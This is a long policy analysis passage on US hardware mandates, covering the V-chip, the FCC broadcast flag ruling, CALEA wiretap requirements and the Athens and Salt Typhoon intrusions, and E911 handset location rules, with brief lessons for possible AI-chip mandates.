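A feature can be worth its cost even if few people use it. If 5% of households use it, the benefits exceed the cost when the average user values it at more than 20 times the cost per household, which is quite possible for a cheap feature. Some households may also value having the option for later. Several Philadelphia parents said the chip would be useful once their children were old enough to stay home alone.

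But what people say they would do is a poor guide to that value. In 2001, 61% of parents who believed they had no V-chip said they would use one if they had it. That group was so large that it must have included many parents who already owned one.

The industry's argument is good if the aim was to give parents a choice, as the 1996 Act described it, but much weaker if the aim was to reduce the violence that children see. A child whose parents don't know about the chip gets no protection from it, however much other families like having one.

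The FCC judged the chip by that harder test in April 2007 and found it "of limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent television content". One reason was that only about 119 million of the 280 million sets in American homes had the chip, but the FCC mainly blamed low awareness, low use and unreliable ratings. It suggested that Congress could restrict violent programmes to late hours, which would protect children without parents having to act but would also limit what adults could watch.

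Congress chose to order another study through the Child Safe Viewing Act, signed in December 2008, which required the FCC to examine newer blocking technologies. In August 2009, nearly ten years after the V-chip mandate took full effect, the FCC reported that a market for such tools existed, that no single tool worked across all media, and that reliable data on awareness and use were still lacking. The FCC opened a second inquiry that October but had issued no report from it by August 2011.

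### The ratings fight of 2026

The ratings are in dispute again. On 22 April 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau asked for comments on changing them, according to TV Tech's *FCC’S Media Bureau Seeks Comments on Children’s Programming Ratings*. Among other things, it asked whether the ratings should show parents when children's programmes include transgender and non-binary themes. The trade associations defended the existing system. Free Press, a public interest group, replied that Congress had left ratings to the industry and that the FCC had no authority over them (TV Tech's *Free Press Argues FCC Lacks Authority to Regulate Children's Programming Ratings*).

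Members of Congress took both sides. In June, 68 House members disputed the FCC's authority (Winslow, 2026, *House Dems `Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to `Censor’ Transgender Content*). In July, 47 others asked for the new labels (Winslow, 2026, *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels*).

New labels would also not work with the V-chips in many older televisions. In 2009 the trade associations counted more than 150 million V-chip sets that could respond only to the existing television and film ratings. Any of those sets still in use could show a programme with a new label, but parents couldn't use the label to block it.

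## Why did the courts strike down the broadcast flag?

The D.C. Circuit struck down the broadcast flag rule because, it ruled, the FCC had no power to make it. Congress had expressly told the FCC to require the V-chip but had given it no such instruction for the broadcast flag, a marker that stations could add to a programme to keep viewers from spreading it over the internet. The FCC decided in November 2003 that digital television receivers must obey the flag, and makers had until 1 July 2005 to comply. The court ruled eight weeks before that deadline.

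### A marker in an open signal

The flag was a short string of bits in the data accompanying a digital programme. Stations broadcast the programme itself unencrypted, so the flag had no effect unless a receiver detected it and limited where the programme could be sent.

The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) left viewers free to copy flagged programmes and use them around the home. A receiver could send a flagged programme to any analogue output, but digital outputs generally had to be protected by an approved technology. Computers could also use an unprotected monitor connection if they reduced each frame to about 350,000 pixels, roughly standard definition. Recordings had to be made with an approved method or locked to the device that made them. Nearly the same limits applied to programmes that a receiver had not checked for a flag, so manufacturers could not avoid the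 limits by skipping the check.

The owner of any receiver that ignored the flag could make an unprotected digital copy and upload it for everyone else. The FCC therefore applied its rules to every device with a digital television tuner, including personal computers. It also restricted sales of demodulators, the parts that turn a broadcast signal into data. A demodulator maker could sell the part only inside a compliant product or to a buyer who had promised the FCC in writing to follow the same rule.

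TV Technology's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* (2003) noted that products without a tuner, such as DVD players, did not have to comply. But a recorder could accept a flagged programme over a protected connection only if its maker had licensed the protection technology. Those licences had their own rules on outputs and copying, so the restrictions still applied when the programme passed from one device to the next.

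Encryption would have needed less policing than the flag, because a set without the key shows no picture, so makers would have had to take a licence whether or not a regulator told them to. The FCC rejected encryption because existing digital sets would have stopped working without extra equipment and agreeing on a standard would take time. The flag let the old sets keep working, but each of them could still leak programmes. The FCC thought this tolerable while there were few such sets, and argued for acting before there were more.

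Critics pointed to other leaks. Anyone could play a programme through an analogue output and digitise it again. The FCC also required only that the protection withstand an ordinary user with widely available tools, such as screwdrivers, soldering irons and debuggers. It accepted that the flag would be a "speed bump" and compared it with the encryption on DVDs. Hackers had broken that encryption, but studios still earned a record $11.6 billion from discs in 2002. The example can also be used to argue against the flag, since studios that kept releasing films on a format with broken protection might also have kept supplying programmes to broadcasters without a flag.

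The threat was also still mostly in the future. According to one estimate submitted to the FCC, uploading an hour of high-definition television over an ordinary home connection could take up to four days. The studios replied that within a few years people would be able to download a high-definition film faster than they could watch it.

### From working group to rule

The design came from the Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup (BPDG), an industry forum. More than 80 representatives of film studios, broadcasters, cable companies and electronics and computer makers took part between November 2001 and June 2002. They agreed on the marker but not on how to choose the approved technologies or how far a programme could travel within a home network. *Requirements for the Protection of Unencrypted Digital Terrestrial Broadcast Content*, a BPDG draft from April 2002, still contained alternative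 wordings in square brackets on several of these points.

The proposed list of approved technologies, *Table A*, shows what the companies were fighting over. The studios supported four entries. One was Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP), which encrypts programmes as they pass between devices. Its backers said it qualified because studios already used or approved it, and Sony Pictures and Warner Bros. confirmed this. The case for the other three, including the video-link protection HDCP, was that DTCP's licensing company had named them as permitted. Under these criteria, the studios and one licensing company would have had a large say in which technologies every maker could use. Philips objected to all four entries and proposed its own system, which the studios would not accept.

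The FCC started from a later proposal by the studios and DTCP's developers, but for the time being it decided to approve technologies itself. The owner of a technology had to certify that it was suitable, and opponents had 20 days to object. In August 2004 the FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004) approved all thirteen applications, including systems from Microsoft, RealNetworks and TiVo. The FCC attached conditions to the approvals and examined the licence terms, including those on patents, later rule changes and the revocation of compromised devices.

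These terms mattered because approving a technology gave force to the private contract behind it. A maker that wanted to use DTCP had to accept its rules on outputs and tamper resistance, and promise not to assert any of its own patents that DTCP required. Under the flag rule, a maker that wanted protected digital outputs would have had to sign such a contract or win approval for its own technology.

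DTCP also used the kind of timing check that CNAS describes for AI chips. To keep programmes within the home, its licensor committed to a 7-millisecond limit on the time for a message and its reply to travel between two devices. At the speed of light, that would allow the devices to be about 1,050 kilometres apart. The limit could keep programmes close to home only because real networks add delays. As a further restriction, DTCP let data pass through no more than three routers.

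### How a Spanish course got the case into court

Nine library and consumer groups, including the American Library Association and Public Knowledge, brought the case. No manufacturer was among the challengers. Thomson and Zenith had told the FCC they intended to build in the flag a year early, and Zenith expected the cost to be very small.

To challenge a rule in a US federal court, a party must have standing, which means showing that the rule would injure it. The FCC did not dispute the groups' standing, but the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which had joined the case on the FCC's side, did. According to *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the judges already seemed convinced at the February hearing that the FCC lacked jurisdiction, but they asked for more evidence on standing before they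 would decide.

In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the groups challenging the flag submitted 13 affidavits, and the D.C. Circuit found that one was enough to give them standing to sue. It came from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library was helping a professor put short clips from a Univision programme online, behind a password, for a distance course in Spanish. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, and the court found a substantial probability that the flag would prevent it.

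The MPAA argued that manufacturers might win approval for equipment that allowed such sharing, so any injury would come from the lack of that equipment, not from the rule. The court called this "specious" because the library could share the clips without the rule and probably could not with it. One injured member of one group was enough for standing, so the judges did not examine the other affidavits. A hardware mandate can therefore be challenged in court even if every manufacturer accepts it.

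### The argument over jurisdiction

The groups also claimed that the rule conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had reasoned badly, but the court decided only whether the FCC had the power to act. American agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Besides its express powers, the FCC has an implied power, called ancillary jurisdiction, to regulate matters when its express duties require it. The Supreme Court recognised this power in 1968, when it let the FCC regulate cable television before Congress had expressly authorised it.

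A rule based on ancillary jurisdiction has to pass two tests:

1. Its subject must fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction under Title I of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio.
2. The rule must be reasonably ancillary to the effective performance of the FCC's statutory responsibilities.

For the first test, the FCC relied on the Act's definition of radio communication, which covers the transmission of pictures and sounds and all "apparatus" that is "incidental to such transmission". The definition includes the receipt of communications as an example. Because a television set is apparatus for receiving communications, the FCC concluded that sets fell within its general jurisdiction even when they were not receiving anything.

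To meet the second test, the FCC cited its duty to manage the move to digital broadcasting. It argued that without protection, studios would save their best programmes for pay television, and viewers would have less reason to switch to digital.

The judges accepted that the FCC has general jurisdiction over a television set while it is receiving a broadcast. But the definition covers apparatus only if it is incidental to transmission, and the flag affected only what a set did with a programme after receiving it, not the broadcast itself or whether the set could receive it. The rule therefore failed the first test, regardless of its possible benefits for digital television.

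The D.C. Circuit also drew on an earlier dispute about the Sears Tower in Chicago. A citizens' committee had asked the FCC to stop construction because the skyscraper would cause ghost images on television screens in the area. The FCC replied that it had no jurisdiction over the building, and another appeals court agreed, because the tower affected radio communication without being part of it.

The line between receiving a programme and using it afterwards is less clear than the opinion suggests. A viewer can forward a live match over the internet while the station is still broadcasting it, and the statutory definition includes "forwarding" as well as receipt. But under the FCC's reading, the first test would exclude almost nothing. If a television set always counts as communication because it can receive broadcasts, so does a computer with a tuner, whatever its owner is doing with it.

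### The powers Congress had given

The judges found further support for their ruling in how Congress had handled other features. When the FCC had regulated the design of home electronics before, Congress had usually passed a specific statute authorizing it.

| Feature | Year of the law | What Congress authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Tuners for all channels | 1962 | The FCC may require sets to receive all television frequencies adequately |
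| Resistance to radio interference | 1982 | The FCC may set standards for home electronics |
| Closed captions | 1990 | The FCC must require sets to display them |
| V-chip | 1996 | The FCC must require sets to let viewers block rated programmes |
| Broadcast flag | None | Nothing |

The court relied on the laws of 1962 and 1982. If the FCC had always had general power over receivers, Congress would not have needed to grant it such narrow powers, or to argue over how narrow they should be. The congressional report on the 1982 law described authority over interference as "now necessary", which implies that the FCC did not have it before.

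The FCC argued that each law limited it only on that law's subject and left its implied power intact elsewhere. The judges replied that an agency does not gain a power just because Congress has not withheld it. The FCC also admitted that it had never used its ancillary jurisdiction over equipment makers in this way before.

Supporters of the flag had offered the FCC another legal basis for the rule, section 336 of the Act, which deals with licences for digital television. Opponents pointed out that the section covered stations, not manufacturers, and the FCC chose not to rely on it. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy supported the rule but wrote that she had worried about the FCC's jurisdiction and hoped a court would review the matter before the rule took effect.

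### Congress did not rescue the rule

To restore the flag after the ruling, Congress would probably have had to give the FCC explicit authority or enact the rules itself, according to Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*. Congress came closest to doing so in 2006, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved a large telecommunications bill that included the flag. The bill stalled, mainly over net neutrality, and the full Senate never voted on it.

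Full-power stations ended analogue broadcasting in June 2009 without the flag. This weakens the FCC's claim that the rule was essential to the digital transition, although some programmes may have moved to pay television because broadcasts lacked protection.

The void rules stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for six years. The FCC's *Broadcast Applications and Proceedings; Fairness Doctrine and Digital Broadcast Television Redistribution Control* (2011) removed them on 9 September 2011 as obsolete and without legal effect. The FCC treated this as an editorial change and did not seek public comment.

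### What an agency would need today

The FCC had also asked the judges to defer to its reading of the Communications Act under the *Chevron* doctrine, which had applied in the 2003 tuner case. They refused because an agency was entitled to deference only where Congress had given it authority to regulate.

Later, in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit struck down an order about how an internet provider managed its network. Comcast conceded that the FCC met the first test, but the FCC failed the second because it relied largely on policy statements that gave it no specific duty. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), however, the Supreme Court held that courts should defer to agencies even about the limits of their own jurisdiction, which gave agencies a better argument than the FCC had in 2005.

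Agencies can no longer make this argument after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries agency that wanted boat owners to pay for the observers the government required them to carry. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still leave choices to an agency, but the courts determine the limits of that discretion. The flag rule would very likely fail again, since it lost even when agencies could expect deference.

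The safest basis for a new hardware mandate is a statute that names the product and the feature and leaves the technical standards to an agency. Giving the agency only a general duty to promote security or innovation would be a much weaker basis. If the feature depends on other firms, as the flag depended on makers of components and recorders, the statute should cover them too.

The agency's legal power should also apply while the feature is operating. An agency with power only over the sale or export of chips could probably require a feature as a condition of either. But if it later ordered the owner to keep the feature switched on, or used the feature to restrict a chip already running in a data centre, the owner could argue, much as the libraries did, that the agency's power had ended with the transaction.

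## How did the US wiretap law reach makers of telephone equipment?

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) required US telephone companies to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. New switches and mobile services were making such taps harder. CALEA avoided both of the legal weaknesses that the broadcast flag exposed. Congress itself defined the duty and placed it on the companies that run the equipment, so it lasts as long as the equipment is in service.

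Telephone companies, or carriers, buy their switches (the computers that connect calls) from manufacturers. Section 103 requires each carrier to ensure that its equipment can support a tap. Section 106 requires carriers to consult their suppliers about current and planned equipment, and requires manufacturers to offer the necessary features "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". Carriers will look for switches with these features so that they can obey the law, and a manufacturer that doesn't offer them risks losing its American customers.

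Foreign manufacturers were in the same position. Nortel of Canada and Siemens of Germany both supplied wiretap software for American networks, although CALEA contained no import ban like the one for televisions. Binding manufacturers through their customers works best when the customers are businesses that the government already regulates. It would have worked badly for television tuners, because the government could not sensibly fine households for owning the wrong set. The FCC also required wireless carriers to meet accuracy standards for locating 911 callers, which affected phone makers in a similar way.

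The manufacturers' duty is fairly light. They must make the features available, but they may still sell switches without them. A carrier may launch a new service even if there is no technical standard for it, but the carrier must still meet section 103.

### Four capabilities and no prescribed design

Under section 103, a carrier's equipment must be capable of:

1. isolating one subscriber's communications, so that the government can intercept those and no others;
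2. isolating call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, if it is reasonably available to the carrier;
3. delivering both in a form that the government can send to a place away from the carrier's premises;
4. doing all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other communications and the secrecy of the tap.

This is a performance standard. To keep it that way, the U.S. Congress added a clause that bars law enforcement agencies from using the Act to require a specific design or to stop a carrier or manufacturer from adopting any equipment or feature.

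Congress also limited who can operate the wiretap function. Under section 105, a tap inside a carrier's switching premises needs lawful authorisation and action by one of the carrier's employees. Staff of the agency seeking the tap may not activate it, according to *CALEA Legal Provisions* (2006) by the Office of the Inspector General, the Department of Justice's internal watchdog. Carriers don't have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

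### The industry writes the standard

Terms such as "reasonably available" are open to dispute, so Section 107 provides a safe harbour under which a carrier or manufacturer that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Anyone who considers the standard deficient can ask the FCC to set technical requirements. Those requirements must use cost-effective methods, protect privacy and keep down the cost to residential customers.

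In June 1996 the FBI set out the capabilities it wanted. An industry group published J-STD-025 in December 1997, a standard that covered many of them but omitted several. In March 1998 DOJ asked the FCC to add nine items, which became known as the punch list. One was access to the digits a suspect dials after a call connects, for example to reach a second number through a calling-card service. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) required everything in J-STD-025 and six of the nine items.

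The industry sued the FCC, and in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the D.C. Circuit upheld the standard's treatment of location and of packet data, the form in which information travels over the internet. But it struck down the FCC's decision on four punch-list items and told the agency to reconsider them. The judges said that Congress had given the industry "the first crack at developing standards" (quoted in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services*, 2006). The FCC could change a standard only after finding it deficient.

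When the FCC reconsidered, the government argued that carriers had to upgrade their switches anyway and that the four items would add nothing to the cost, according to RCR Wireless. The FCC (2002) again found that CALEA authorised all the items, and it ordered carriers to provide them by 30 June 2002, nearly eight years after the Act.

Carriers originally had until October 1998 to add the basic wiretap capabilities. The FCC moved that deadline to June 2000 because no available technology met even the industry's own standard. The FBI then offered to support further extensions for carriers that shared their upgrade schedules and didn't delay upgrades in the areas most important to law enforcement.

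| Extended deadline | Carriers that applied (approximate) | Switches affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2002 | 1,400 | 10,784 |
| 30 June 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
| 30 June 2006 | 400 | 1,287 |

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), blamed the delay mainly on the dispute over standards. Qwest, a carrier, said the punch list made up only 5% of the capabilities law enforcement required, so an argument over a small part of the function held up much of the rest. But the first deadline, October 1998, was probably never realistic. One carrier told the auditors that wiretap software generally takes 18 to 24 months to develop. At that pace, software for a standard published in December 1997 would have been late even without a lawsuit.

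The FBI complained that the industry controlled the process. The FBI had one vote in the standards groups, and in 2003 it withdrew from work on a standard for wireless data after the group rejected its contributions several times. It wanted companies to have to explain why a feature was not feasible, instead of having to explain why it needed one. One carrier's representatives replied that the FBI would get further by securing the basic requirements first and adding others later. The punch-list dispute partly supports that advice.

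### Who paid, and what the money bought

Congress authorised $500 million to pay for modifying equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If the government didn't pay, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment comply.

The FBI spent most of the money on software licences, which it bought directly from manufacturers, including Nortel, Lucent, Motorola and Siemens. Carriers could then install the software for free on old or new switches. The fund therefore subsidised new equipment too, although Congress had meant it mainly for old equipment.

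The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, in *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), put the final cost of the licences at $451.7 million. The FBI had spent only about $7.5 million on installing, activating and testing the software. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007, which left $5,037 in the fund.

The auditors could not judge whether the licences were worth the price. Section 106 required manufacturers to charge a reasonable price, but they would not give the FBI adequate information about their costs. The FBI did negotiate prices substantially below the manufacturers' first proposals.

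A licence had no effect until a carrier activated the software. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported FBI estimates that, by early 2006, the software was active on only 10 to 20% of landline switches, about 50% of pre-1995 wireless switches and 90% of newer wireless switches.

Five landline carriers gave the auditors more favorable figures. They said the software was active on 39% of their 4,135 older switches and all 1,285 newer ones, or 54% overall. Those that hadn't finished activating it on their older switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay. Activation could be cheap. In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers $4.5 million to activate 1,825 switches, or about $2,500 per switch, though another carrier had asked for $170 million.

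Nobody knew how many switches nationwide complied. CALEA did not require carriers to prove compliance, and the FCC didn't know how many carriers existed, because the states license them. The FBI inferred that carriers that stopped asking for extensions had complied.

By 2006 the FBI had never gone to court to enforce CALEA. It explained that old switches counted as compliant until the government paid to upgrade them, and that newer ones had extensions. An industry representative instead concluded that DOJ had never found a case in which a carrier's failure to comply deprived it of important evidence. Local police found suing too slow, and one official said he would have to wait three months for a hearing when he needed the tap immediately.

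The purchasing chain seems to have worked well for new switches. For switches already in use, the government had to pay first for the software and then for its activation, and many old switches still lacked the wiretap capability.

### Broadband and internet telephony

CALEA does not apply to "information services", which include information storage, electronic publishing and messaging software. But Congress let the FCC extend the Act to a transmission or switching service that replaces much of local telephone service, if the FCC finds that doing so would benefit the public.

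In September 2005 the FCC used this clause to extend the law to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone system. Its 2006 order gave them all until 14 May 2007 to comply. The FCC chose a single deadline partly to keep criminals from moving to networks with later deadlines. It also decided that it could enforce the law itself, rather than leaving all enforcement to the courts.

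The D.C. Circuit upheld the extension in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009). The same court had struck down the broadcast flag 13 months earlier. In both cases the FCC was applying its rules to products they had not covered before, but CALEA contained a clause that let it do so.

Messaging software remained outside the Act. A broadband provider must be able to hand over a suspect's traffic, but it doesn't have to decrypt messages encrypted by someone else's app. The provider can therefore comply fully and still give the police little they can read.

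### The case for law enforcement

Supporters of the mandate argue that it preserves a power the police already had. Under CALEA, police still need a court order or other lawful authorisation. The law dealt with cases where they had that authorisation but the carrier couldn't carry out the wiretap. Carriers had little commercial reason to solve this problem themselves, because making a network easier to tap would attract few customers.

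Before the software was introduced, police and carrier staff had to go to the switch in person, and investigators could wait several weeks for the data. Where the software is active, a carrier can set up taps across its whole network from one place and run more of them at once, and agencies often receive the data within a day. A carrier official confirmed to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the old method had been slow and expensive.

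The poor figures for landlines also understate how useful the mandate was. In 2004, 88% of court-authorised wiretaps involved portable devices such as mobile phones and pagers, and only 5% were for homes. Wireless networks mattered most to investigators, and most new switches in those networks had active software. Four landline carriers said that from under 1% to 6.25% of the orders they received needed CALEA's features.

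The mandate's supporters can also point to its safeguards. A standard function has to separate one subscriber's calls from everyone else's, and a carrier employee has to activate it. An improvised tap might protect subscribers less.

Law enforcement's main complaint was that the mandate covered too little. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed taps. Sixteen involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service that carriers had introduced before they could intercept it. Three involved internet telephony, and none involved a landline. A New York official said that carriers were "putting law enforcement out of business" by releasing new technology without a way to tap it and by charging high fees. DOJ wanted to deal with such gaps before they became widespread. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, since CALEA's first standard took years to implement.

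The gaps' effect on investigations is harder to judge. Of 723 agencies that answered the auditors' survey, 641 had done no electronic surveillance in 2004. Most of these said they hadn't needed any, 146 said they couldn't afford it, and only eight said a carrier had been unable to do it. The auditors concluded that the slow rollout on landlines had little apparent effect on criminal investigations. But several agencies told them they don't seek a court order when they know the carrier can't execute it, so many failures may never have been counted.

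### The wrong people can use a wiretap function

The security objection is that a function built to copy calls for the police can copy them for someone else. This happened in Greece, in a case that Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

In August 2004, intruders installed rogue software on three Vodafone Greece switches. They used it to tap about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, senior ministers, military officers and activists. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of the switches, had designed its wiretap system in two parts. One part copied calls inside the switch, and the other was a management program in which the carrier's staff entered each tap request. Staff could detect an illegal tap by comparing the requests in the program with the taps that were running.

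Vodafone had not bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 had put the copying function into its switches, and the intruders operated it directly. Their software sent a copy of each tapped call to mobile phones they controlled. It kept the list of tapped numbers in its own area of memory and hid itself from the commands that staff used to inspect the switch. Without the management program, Vodafone also had no list of wiretap requests to compare with the taps actually running.

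The taps were discovered by accident after the intruders updated their software in January 2005. The update stopped some text messages from being delivered, and Ericsson found the rogue code while investigating the fault. Vodafone removed the code in March, which probably warned the intruders. They were still unidentified when Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in July 2007.

According to Spinellis, the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin took the case as evidence that built-in wiretap functions are attractive targets. Legal safeguards such as section 105 offer little protection against this kind of attack, because an intruder who has rewritten the software can get around the rule that an employee must activate each tap.

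The Vodafone case in Greece is stronger evidence against unguarded wiretap functions in general than against mandates. Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the rogue software removed. The wiretap function was there because Ericsson had included it in an upgrade. A mandate could still increase the risk of misuse, because a manufacturer that must build a function for some customers may find it easiest to ship it to all of them.

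The intruders were also skilled enough to alter 29 blocks of the switch's code, so they might have managed to write their own copying function, though having one ready-made surely helped. Bellovin stressed logging and procedures, and Vodafone's were poor. It kept some logs for only five days and lost others in an upgrade during the investigation.

### Salt Typhoon and the limits of section 105

In September 2024 it became public that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight US communications companies as part of a spying campaign in dozens of countries. The FCC, in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), attributes the break-ins to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Its account shows that a foreign state got into the kind of companies that CALEA requires to have wiretap functions.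 It doesn't settle whether the group reached the wiretap systems themselves, so it isn't evidence that those functions helped the intruders.

On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled, with immediate effect, that section 105 requires carriers to protect their networks against all unlawful interception. It reasoned that an attacker could enter through an office computer or a supplier and eventually compromise the surveillance systems. It said carriers were therefore unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The FCC also proposed broader rules that would have required communications companies to maintain cybersecurity plans.

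The FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal on 20 November 2025. The vote was 2–1, according to USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), in which three industry associations welcomed the decision. The FCC now reads section 105 as covering only the interception of communications in transit, not stored data, and only within a carrier's switching premises. It also concluded that it must adopt rules before it can enforce the Act's duties directly. It preferred to work with carriers, which had agreed to fix known flaws faster and tighten access to their systems.

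The November decision fits the text better, because Congress wrote "within its switching premises". That wording would still cover an Athens-style tap on live calls inside a switch. But the January ruling had the better engineering argument, since an intruder can start in a less protected part of the network and work towards the switches. Under the November decision, CALEA requires carriers to have a wiretap function but not to secure the rest of the network, through which an intruder might reach it. Some carriers have security duties under other laws, such as state rules on customer data, but the rest of the protection depends largely on what carriers do voluntarily.

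## How did accuracy targets for 911 calls put location hardware in phones?

The FCC also influenced phone makers indirectly, by requiring carriers to tell emergency services where mobile callers are. A 911 operator can look up a landline's fixed address, but a mobile caller can be anywhere, and may be lost or unable to speak. By 2011, 69% of 911 calls came from mobile phones (Ford, *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service*).

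The FCC's rules of 1996 had two phases. In Phase I, carriers had to pass on the caller's number and the position of the mast that received the call, which can leave several square kilometres to search. Phase II required the caller's latitude and longitude. As the NTIA, another federal agency, quoted the rule, it demanded an accuracy of 125 metres for all calls under a formula called root mean square (RMS):

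RMS error = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n),

where e is the distance between the reported and the true position in each of n calls. Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight. If 99 calls are 50 metres out and one is 2 kilometres out, the RMS error is about 206 metres, and the carrier fails because of a single call. The FCC (1999) replaced this formula with targets for a percentage of calls, which it considered "more workable and understandable".

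### Two ways to find a phone

Carriers could measure a caller's position from the network. A phone's signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if it reaches one mast a microsecond later than another, the phone is about 300 metres further from that mast. That puts the phone on a curve between the two masts. A third mast gives a second curve, and the phone is where the curves cross. The FCC noted that this method needs no change to handsets. However, it fails where the phone can't reach three masts, as on many country roads.

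The alternative was to measure the position in the handset, usually with assisted GPS. The phone contains a satellite receiver, and the network tells it which satellites to look for so that it finds its position faster. This method is more accurate outdoors, but phones already in use had no receiver, so a rule that covered all calls from the start favoured the network method. In 1999 the FCC set separate targets so that handset methods could compete.

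| Method | Target for 67% of calls | Target for 95% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Within 100 metres | Within 300 metres |
| Handset | Within 50 metres | Within 150 metres |

Carriers that chose handset-based location had to locate callers twice as accurately, but they got time to phase in the new phones. According to FindLaw's *GPS Update*, many companies developing GPS products thought the stricter target validated their approach.

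This performance standard was a compromise, since the required accuracy depended on the technology. A single target of 50 metres might have ruled out the network method, while a single target of 100 metres would have given carriers no credit for using the more accurate handset method. In 2011 the FCC moved towards a single standard by deciding to end the looser network target at some point after 2019 and requiring new networks to meet the handset target from the start (Benton Institute's *FCC Strengthens E911 Location Accuracy for Wireless Services*). Carriers could still use either technology.

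### What a 67% target permits

Suppose a carrier makes 1,000 test calls from known places in one county. The handset rule in eCFR's *911 Service* now requires 67% of calls to be within 50 metres and 90% within 150 metres. The carrier's results are:

- 690 calls within 50 metres
- 220 calls between 50 and 150 metres
- 90 calls more than 150 metres out

The carrier passes with 69% and 91%. The rule sets no limit on the error in the remaining 90 calls, so a position that is off by 200 metres counts the same as one that is off by 20 kilometres, or as no position at all. The phone has 30 seconds to produce a position, and the carrier may exclude calls that end sooner.

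A carrier can also pass a small test by chance. One that actually locates only 63% of callers within 50 metres would pass a 100-call test almost a quarter of the time, but a 1,000-call test only about once in 200 attempts.

The area over which a carrier averages its results can matter even more. Suppose a carrier makes 900 test calls in a city, where 75% are accurate enough, and 100 in a rural county, where only 10% are. Its average is 68.5%, so it passes despite the poor rural results. *FCC Accuracy Requirements for Wireless Carriers*, by APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, describes carriers that wanted to average over large regions in this way. In 2010 the FCC required carriers to meet the targets in each county or each call centre's area.

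In return, the FCC required carriers to locate only 80% of calls to within 150 metres, down from 95%, with the share rising to 90% in 2019. Carriers could also exempt up to 15% of counties from this target because of dense forest, so some of the people hardest to find on foot had the weakest guarantee.

### How the duty reached the handset

Carriers that chose the handset method had to start selling location-capable phones by 1 October 2001, seven months later than the FCC had first planned. All new digital phones they activated had to be location-capable by the end of 2002, and 95% of their subscribers had to have such a phone by the end of 2005. In practice, "location-capable" meant having a GPS chip, according to an Associated Press account in Fierce Network's *US carriers face fines over emergency phone rule*.

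The 95% deadline was unusual because it covered phones already in use. A television maker complied once its new sets had the right tuner, but a carrier also had to get its customers to replace their old phones. If a quarter of a carrier's subscribers had a GPS phone at the end of 2002 and its total number of subscribers stayed constant, about 60% of the remaining old phones had to be replaced each year to meet the deadline. New subscribers made the target easier to reach, while customers who were happy with their old phones made it harder.

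Several carriers missed the deadline. Engadget's *FCC gets around to proposing fines for E911 misses* gives the share of subscribers with location-capable phones at the end of 2005:

| Network | Share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| US Cellular | 89% | 6 points |
| Alltel | 84% | 11 points |
| Sprint | 81% | 14 points |
| Nextel | 74% | 21 points |

In 2001, the FCC issued separate orders on Nextel's plan and Sprint's waiver request. Sprint Nextel, formed from the two companies, later asked for two more years to meet the deadline for location-capable handset penetration (FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007)). US Cellular asked for six more months. Two industry associations wanted the FCC to suspend the deadline for everyone, and the FCC replied that this "would render meaningless the handset penetration requirement"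 (RCR Wireless' *FCC could fine Sprint Nextel, others for failing to meet E-911 mandate*).

The carriers depended on other companies' products. Sprint Nextel blamed a software fault in Motorola phones, according to jscarbo's *FCC fines Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular over E911*. Kirby (2007) reports in *Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular E911 Cases Referred to FCC's Enforcement Bureau* that US Cellular wasn't sure whether a significant percentage of its subscribers even had location-capable phones.

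In August 2007 the FCC proposed fines of about $1.3 million for Sprint Nextel, $1 million for Alltel and $500,000 for US Cellular. If replacing a customer's phone cost $50, Sprint Nextel's fine would have paid for about 26,000 replacements, enough for only a tiny fraction of its customers. A carrier that considered only the fine and the cost of replacing its customers' phones would have chosen the fine.

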